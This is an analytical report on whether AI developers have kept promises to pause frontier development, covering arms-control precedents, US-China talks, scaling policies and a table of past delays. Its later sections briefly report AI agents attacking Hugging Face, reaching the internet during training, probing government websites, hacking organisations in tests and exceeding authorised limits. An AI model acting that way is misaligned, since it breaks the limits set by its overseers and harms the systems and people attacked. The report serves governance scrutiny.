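In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, which combine DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists replaced it with safety rules and a ban on the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The pause worked because the field was small, governments provided much of its money and could insist on the rules, and hardly any industry existed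 that could lose sales. The scientists also gave up very little, since most could soon resume work. AI companies finance themselves, and they would have to give up far more in a halt of several decades.

**Nuclear tests.** The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because they were harder to detect and the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections. Compliance was good, but the two countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, mostly underground. France and China didn't sign, and continued testing in the atmosphere for years. Similarly, if an AI treaty covered only large training runs, developers could move their work to whatever inspectors couldn't see.

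The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites. But the agreement didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides added more and their arsenals kept growing. Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research for much the same reason, because developers with a fixed number of chips would otherwise try to get more out of each one.

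**Biological weapons.** The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 with no inspections. The Soviet Union helped found it, then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. The West learned how large the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, one of its former leaders, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The Soviet programme is the strongest historical argument against trusting a promise to halt AI, and a good argument for protecting whistleblowers. However, a secret AI programme with a data centre of 100,000 chips would be harder to hide than a biological weapons programme, which needs nothing so conspicuous.

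**Genetically edited babies.** Dozens of countries prohibit editing an embryo's genes to produce a child. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other scientists condemned him, and no rush to copy him followed. The case is encouraging because the restraint survived this open violation. Most parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead, so demand for editing is low, and edited babies give a country no quick military advantage. Even so, American start-ups were raising money for research on the technique by 2025.

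A halt on AGI might not survive a single failure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear powers low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired the bomb, and the world survived. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so their treaty would have to prevent every attempt to build one. Someone who expects the first dangerous AI to be containable can accept a treaty that occasionally fails.

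AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. The START treaty on nuclear arsenals took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, and missiles changed slowly enough for diplomats to keep up. Fudan University's analysts point out that companies now update frontier models every few weeks or months, so several generations could pass before anyone signed. A treaty could address this by leaving the numerical limits to a technical body, as the draft does, but governments would have to trust that body a great deal.

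### What the governments have said

US President Donald Trump has refused to slow AI development. When Amodei published his first pacing essay in September, Trump dismissed fear of AI as a "hoax". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he later said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to Sinha, a proposal for the industry to regulate itself failed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI telephoned Trump.

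China's objection to the essay was different and concerned American controls on chips. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that all parties should work together on AI. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook for containing China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown that applied equally to both countries, and China's minister of state security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power. Amodei's plan does not adequately address this problem. The draft treaty would let every member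 buy chips for monitored use, but that would mean giving up the controls Amodei considers essential.

On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the US and China set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents, but kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Trump and Xi Jinping approved the idea at their Washington summit that week. They also agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

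The announcement didn't say when the alert channel would start, which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share, as the Greek site InfoCom (2026) noted. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need laws requiring their own companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought, according to the same article, that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

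Bessent said on 10 November that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be useful, but neither this exchange nor an alert channel would limit what anyone may build.

Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their treaty in six stages. The second includes secure channels between officials, confidential lists of data centres and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on limits don't begin until the third. The September agreement therefore covers part of the second stage. Advance notice of training runs would be the obvious next step, since it would require little of either side and give each practice in checking the other's claims.

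### What the public wants

American opinion is more cautious than American policy. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% supported a conditional ban on superintelligence. Gallup's *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) found that 80% of American adults chose to have the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% chose the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules.

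The wording of both questions makes restraint fairly easy to support. Neither poll measured how many people would accept higher unemployment in the technology industry, Chinese inspectors in American data centres, or air strikes on a country that refused to stop. The Gallup question also combined AI safety with data security, which people may value for reasons unrelated to AGI. The polls suggest that an American president who wanted to negotiate a halt would start with public sympathy, but it is much less certain that this sympathy would survive the terms of an actual treaty.

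## Whether developers kept their written promises to stop

Until governments agree on a halt, the rules that could make a frontier developer stop are mostly ones it wrote itself, and it is hard to check whether it has kept them. Suppose a company says it will build AGI for as long as less careful rivals are building it. While it has such rivals, nothing it does can contradict that plan, even racing as fast as it can. Amodei's promise to stop if he came to think nobody could build AI safely is also hard to check, because only he knows what he thinks.

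A stop condition, a circumstance written down in advance in which a developer says it will halt or delay, is easier to test. Four questions cover most of it:

1. Did the condition occur?
2. Did the company then do what it had said?
3. Did it change the promise before the promise applied?
4. Who checked?

A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it before it has to act on it. That isn't always dishonest, since people learn things and some promises were mistakes. But if a company drops its promises whenever they are about to become hard to keep, rivals and governments can't rely on them.

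### OpenAI's Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

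OpenAI later used the clause to reassure people. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) presents the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure that would align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. It also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026).

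Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the safety-conscious project. If Amodei is right that powerful AI is a year or two away, his company could well have a better-than-even chance of building it within two years. OpenAI could doubt the forecast, deny that Anthropic is value-aligned, or answer that it is just as close to AGI itself. The last answer is hard to fault, because the clause covers only a project that gets close "before we do" and so never requires OpenAI to stop in a tight race.

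OpenAI has kept competing with Anthropic, and it doesn't appear to have published an assessment of whether a rival meets the condition. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 leave out the promise. Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. His argument is a reason not to help a single rival win, but it doesn't address the worry about haste that led OpenAI to make the promise.

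The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the company had neither withdrawn the promise nor repeated it. Nobody outside OpenAI is responsible for deciding whether the condition has been met. It would be too strong to say that OpenAI broke the promise, because the wording gives the company so many ways to avoid acting on it.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic (2023) made a much more precise promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published that September. The policy has a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous abilities. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can do a little of what it would need to survive and copy itself without help. Each level required security measures before training and safeguards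 before release. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the measures for a level.

Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model for the next level's abilities every three months, and also whenever its effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. The tests would trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin, so a model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still lack the dangerous abilities. If a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

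Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. In a footnote, it said that when it measured how much danger a model added, it would not count other companies' models as part of the existing danger, because that could start a race to the bottom. It allowed itself to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

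People had good reason to take Anthropic's commitment to pause seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, the company called it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. In its public announcement, it said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety fell behind. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

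By then Anthropic had begun to edit the details. Anthropic publishes every version and a summary of the changes:

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Regular tests every six months instead of three; no fixed sixfold margin |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No promise to define each level before reaching the one below it |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a state |
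| 3.0 | February 2026 | Any duty to delay depends on competitors |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic may still pause when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | An oversight trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Less than two months earlier, it had dropped its promise to define ASL-4, on the grounds that dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into levels. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, on the grounds that few employees would be able to steal a model anyway. Both reasons may be true, but a company that has almost finished preparing for a standard knows which parts it would fail, so a change at that point deserves more suspicion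 than the same change a year earlier.

Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready for the release, so it didn't need to pause. This is the best evidence in the policy's favour. The company had to build filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, and it says it built them faster because of the deadline.

Anthropic also reported small failures. In the first year, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. One way it addressed the lateness was to allow six months between tests. This makes the rule easier to keep without making anyone safer, although the company argues that the extra time leads to better tests.

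The next threshold concerned models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

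Anthropic must delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. This delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic must also delay if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures. That delay lasts until Anthropic's own measures are at least as good.

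In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop only if somebody else was closer to AGI. Anthropic promises to delay only if it is well ahead or if all its competitors are careful, so it has no duty to delay when a careless rival is close behind. If the race is as close as Amodei thinks, neither company's promise necessarily requires it to hold back, even though a close race is when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

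Anthropic's main reason for the change is that risk depends on the whole industry. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds three others in the announcement of the new version:

- The evidence is ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which means it can't show that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.
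- Governments have moved slowly, and American politics has turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- A single company may be unable to meet the highest standards. RAND considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining ASL-4 loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

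The argument about competitors applied in 2023 too, though, and Anthropic wrote then that their dangerous models wouldn't excuse its own. The argument about governments is better, because the company had hoped they would be helping by the time it reached the thresholds that required the most demanding safeguards, and they weren't. But a company that needs others' help to keep a promise should say so when it makes the promise.

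Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the policy change, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company kept its promise. He says the policy always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones, although he accepts that readers could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself to them. He is right about the October 2024 version, in which Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. The 2023 version gives him less support, because its explicit exception was for an imminent global catastrophe, not ordinary competition.

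Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking the old rule. But he counts it as breaking promises that people had relied on, and expects it to make agreements between companies and with governments harder. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than leaving in place commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also fears that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

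OpenAI gave itself a similar exception in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now lack robust commitments against releasing AI they consider highly dangerous. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, a competitor of all three, but anyone can check the claim against the companies' own documents.

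Anthropic passes the narrow test because, by its own account, it changed the promise before the condition for pausing had occurred, and it did so openly. But it made the change just as it was finding it hard to deny that the condition had occurred. Anthropic was also the only judge of that, so outsiders can't tell how close it was to having to pause.

### Who checks Anthropic now

Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that appoints some of the directors. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether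 its decisions were safe. A risk report must get a full outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information.

Anthropic has also replaced some firm commitments with public goals that it grades itself. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways around its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Goals like this produce useful work, but they can't replace a stop condition because Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything if it misses one.

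The company can still choose to pause, and in November it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

### The disputed promise not to push the frontier

Some critics also accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise not to release models that advance the state of the art. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed this was company policy. The writer Gwern Branwen got the same impression from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As he remembers it, Anthropic would build leading models for safety research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for somebody else to release better ones first.

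Anthropic's early behaviour was consistent with this. It held back the first version of Claude, and said in March 2023 that it had begun releasing the model because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Claude 2 was weaker than GPT-4. But in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as better than its rivals on most common tests.

Nobody has produced a written promise by Anthropic to stay behind other developers. Some employees say that staying behind was a strategy at the time and never a commitment. Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy does not require it, and the company wrote there that its goal was "not to prohibit development" of more dangerous models but to make them safe to use. In a fundraising document that TechCrunch reported in April 2023, Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. It predicted that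 whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch, so investors who read the document had little reason to expect the company to stay behind.

Two people probably heard something like it from Amodei, since they had no obvious reason to invent the same story. He may have been describing a plan that they took for a pledge, or he may have let them believe what they wanted. Either way, it is a weak example of a broken promise but a good illustration of why private assurances are worth so little. With no written text, we can't say what would have counted as breaking a promise.

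### What the scorecards measure

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing of models, better security and public reports. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored what each company had disclosed against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights from theft, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 at zero.

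A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also get one. Companies have a fair reason not to describe their defences in detail. For this section, the more important limit is that none of the eight commitments was a promise to stop, so OpenAI could lead the table and still have no working stop condition.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. However, each company could choose its own thresholds, which turned out to be the weak point of the commitments.

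*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice from all 12 would have scored 52%. Among the most common gaps were failures to say how much risk a company would tolerate and what abilities would make it pause development. A company that leaves out the second has made no specific promise to stop that it could be shown to have broken.

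Even the simpler parts of the Seoul agreement led to disputes and delays. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its word by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. xAI published only a draft framework by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

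The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly. For its December 2025 index, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in areas such as current harms, governance and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D for existential safety, which includes whether the company has a credible plan for controlling AGI. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence and chose the indicators, so a low grade partly reflects its view of what companies ought to do. The index came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

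### What companies said and what they lobbied for

A company that says competition keeps it from stopping alone should want a law that makes every developer stop, so its lobbying is a good test of whether it means what it says.

Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, was milder. It would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and to be able to shut those models down, and it would have let the state sue developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal, which is consistent with Altman's testimony. But Congress was nowhere near passing a federal law, so in practice OpenAI was choosing to have no law rather than an imperfect state law.

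Anthropic said it would support SB 1047 only with amendments. It wanted the state to act mainly after a catastrophe rather than enforce safety standards beforehand, and opposed a new state agency to oversee developers. The bill's sponsor accepted many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

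Two years later, Amodei wants regulators to be able to block a model's training before the model has harmed anyone. He may well have changed his mind because the danger is nearer. But in 2024 Anthropic helped weaken the kind of power it now asks for, and the industry has had two fewer years to get used to it.

Governor Newsom signed California's next attempt, a transparency law called SB 53, in September 2025. OpenAI had asked him to treat companies as compliant if they already followed similar federal or European rules. Anthropic had endorsed the bill three weeks before he signed it, but it was already doing most of what the law requires, so it would have to change little to comply.

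SB 53 also lets the state fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. This should make written promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Anthropic released its looser policy eight weeks later. Anthropic doesn't give the law as a reason and uses a separate document to comply with it, so the timing may be a coincidence.

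The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill was too broad and that its fines could hurt smaller companies. The objection was poor because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December after agreeing to changes that brought it close to SB 53 and removed the ban. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result.

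AI developers and their executives have also funded political groups. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, giving in his own name rather than the company's, helped to fund Leading the Future, a group with more than $100 million that campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, when he ran for Congress. Google and Meta gave $10 million to a group supporting candidates for California's legislature, Transformer reported in January 2026. The next month, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

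Shakeel Hashim of Transformer thinks even Anthropic has asked for too little regulation. In January, Amodei wanted transparency laws first and binding rules later, even though he expected powerful AI soon. Hashim notes that California took almost three years after ChatGPT's release to pass a fairly light transparency law. Amodei's November proposals largely meet this objection, but they came ten months later, which is a long time on his own forecast.

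Anthropic's record on these three bills is better than OpenAI's, but neither company fought for a law that would have forced it to stop. This weakens the excuse that only competition keeps them from stopping. If that were true, they would have had good reason to welcome a law that also bound their rivals.

### Whether advocates of restraint do better

In March 2023, Elon Musk signed the letter calling for a six-month pause on training models stronger than GPT-4. He had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter came out. He later said he had never expected a pause and had signed to put his view on record. He did nothing that the letter opposed, because xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4. But xAI couldn't have built a stronger model within six months, so a pause would have held back everyone ahead of him while he hired staff and bought chips.

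In Musk's favour, he supported SB 1047 in 2024, while most of his competitors opposed it. That is better evidence of sincerity than the letter, since the bill would have placed a burden on his own company, xAI.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has supported both sides, as a campaigner and an investor. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed its letter, but he was also an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. He has explained such investments as a way to displace money from people who care less about safety, and has acknowledged that creating another AI company is also a form of proliferation. His reasoning applies the case for a careful developer to shareholders, and it has the same weakness, since a worried investor can speed the growth of a company that would have struggled to raise money elsewhere. Tallinn's campaigning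 does at least run against his financial interest, because a halt would make his shares worth much less.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has changed course more completely than any company. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, under another name, to build advanced AI as soon as possible. He soon decided such an AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute began researching how to build a safe one. In 2020 it admitted its main line of research had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced it would put most of its effort into persuading governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

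The institute broke no promise, because it had never promised to keep trying. It explained each change, and admitting failure meant giving up the work it was known for. It also had much less to lose than a frontier developer, because it had no models to sell and no investors expecting a return.

Its influence on AI companies is harder to defend. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel's fund became one of the company's first major backers. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting so many people in it. Altman enjoys provoking his critics, so his remark isn't a reliable measure of Yudkowsky's influence. But several of the people now asking for a halt helped start the race to build AGI, mostly because they thought the right people could make AI safe.

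## Whether developers have held back when it cost them

Whether a developer holds back is worth checking separately from whether it keeps its promises, because it can keep every promise without ever holding anything back, and it can delay a model when no promise requires it to. A delay is stronger evidence of restraint if the company gave up sales or part of its lead, and if an outsider can confirm what happened. It is weaker evidence if the work would have been late anyway, or if the company kept using the withheld model itself.

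### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. It released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam in bulk. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

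Anyone could confirm that OpenAI had delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model, because it wasn't available to download. But OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it had no products to sell and the announcement made GPT-2 famous. The delay also didn't hold back the technology for long, because two young researchers released a copy of about the same size in August. Tech Trenches counts GPT-2 as the first in a long series of alarms that worked as advertising. That may be unfair to people who had never seen such a model before, but the case doesn't show that a developer would give up anything valuable.

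Anthropic may have given up much more in 2022. According to its *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, the company trained the first version of Claude that spring and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Claude went on sale in March 2023, most of a year later. That is longer than Amodei's figure of six months, perhaps because a new model needs more work before release. In the meantime, OpenAI released ChatGPT and became the best-known AI company in the world. If Anthropic had released Claude earlier, it might have taken that place, or hardly anyone might have noticed. The dates come from Anthropic, but the story is hard to explain as marketing, because the company didn't advertise at the time that it was withholding a model.

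### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos

In February 2025 members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to come out, might help people make biological weapons. He ordered more tests, even though rivals were rushing out their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg report, says Amodei found the decision painful. A week's delay was a small loss, though he couldn't have known beforehand that the tests would go well.

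Amodei's best example is Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June 2026 while it strengthened the safeguards against hacking. During that time, only a small group of cyber-defence partners could use models of this class. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei listed this among nine decisions he said had cost Anthropic commercially. Another was making its biological safeguards so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point.

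In October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore led this rival at that skill for roughly eight months, and kept its models off general sale for about four of those months. That is a real sacrifice, and outsiders could see when the models went on sale, although the February date comes from Anthropic. The list as a whole is weaker evidence, because Amodei chose the examples himself while answering a critic and had no reason to include decisions that went the other way. According to Freedom Bunker, a group on the chat service Discord also got access to Mythos on the first day, despite the restriction.

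### OpenAI's two pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. It announced this on 18 August and said the pause had lasted two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run. The dates come from OpenAI, and they don't show whether Astra would have come out sooner without these pauses.

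OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September it stopped a training run after an agent had reached the internet and queried an outside chatbot. It then said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, a condition that set no date and left the decision to OpenAI.

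It is unclear when this second pause ended, or whether it has fully ended. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November, so some of the work had probably resumed by then, although the company may have done much of that model's training before the pause.

OpenAI's clearest sacrifice was GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model after internal tests showed that it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* adds that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. However, OpenAI had a replacement on the market within about two months.

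### Anthropic's summer halt and Meta's delay

On 31 August Anthropic announced, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. It had also paused for several weeks its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. Its models had broken into real organisations during tests, so stopping those tests was the minimum to be expected. Fable 5.1 came out the next day. Halting tests also has a downside for safety, because the company learns less about how well its models can hack.

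Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, which made it an argument that companies can restrain themselves. The argument is weak without details of how long the delay lasted and what Meta fixed. Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model hacked another company during a test, so it may simply have been repairing a known fault.

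### The measures announced on 30 November

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to a model it hadn't begun to pretrain, although Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes it as a pause in the release of the company's latest model. Amodei describes two other delays. Anthropic paused the general release of some new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, weren't good enough for them. It also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei calls these delays costly, but his description gives no model names or dates, so outsiders can't estimate what they cost.

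The limit on internal use probably matters more for safety than its coverage suggests, since an unreleased model can still speed up its developer's research. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*.

The 14-day wait before new frontier models can help with capabilities research is a smaller sacrifice. It is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the wait Amodei wants the law to require. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the 14-day wait is experimental. Tech Trenches complains that Amodei doesn't say in the essay who will check that the wait is observed or log which jobs use the new model.

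Moving staff may be the biggest sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The first group moved indefinitely, so the loss to capabilities work doesn't end in January. Anthropic would also find it hard to reverse these moves secretly, because so many employees would know.

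Anthropic had already disclosed the pretraining delay in its stock market prospectus on 26 October, saying it had chosen to wait "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that Anthropic then told Axios about a pretraining delay before publishing the essay. Some delay probably did occur, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal trouble. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and may have seen the original schedule.

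| What the developer held back | How long | Trigger | What carried on | Cost | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: full GPT-2 (2019) | 9 months | Fear of misuse | Release of smaller versions | Small | Yes |
| Anthropic: first Claude (2022) | About 6 months, by its own account | Doubts about safety | Internal research | Possibly very large | Release date only |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Almost a week | Warning about biological weapons | Fundraising | Small | Press report |
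| Anthropic: Mythos-class models (2026) | About 4 months | Hacking ability | Use by selected partners | Part of its lead | Release date only |
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning (August) | 2 weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Attack on Hugging Face | Preparations to launch GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | No |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use with top models (September) | End unclear | Agents reaching the internet or probing government sites | Sales of released models | Unknown | No |
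| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Work on other models | Up to about 2 months of sales | Press report |
| Anthropic: some tests and training environments (summer) | Several weeks | Intrusions during tests | Launch of Fable 5.1 | Unknown | No |
| Meta: a Muse model | Unknown | Safety and security concerns | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Anthropic: next pretraining run (November) | At least 6 weeks | No incident, it says | Smaller research runs and sales | Part of its lead | Prospectus, but no independent check |
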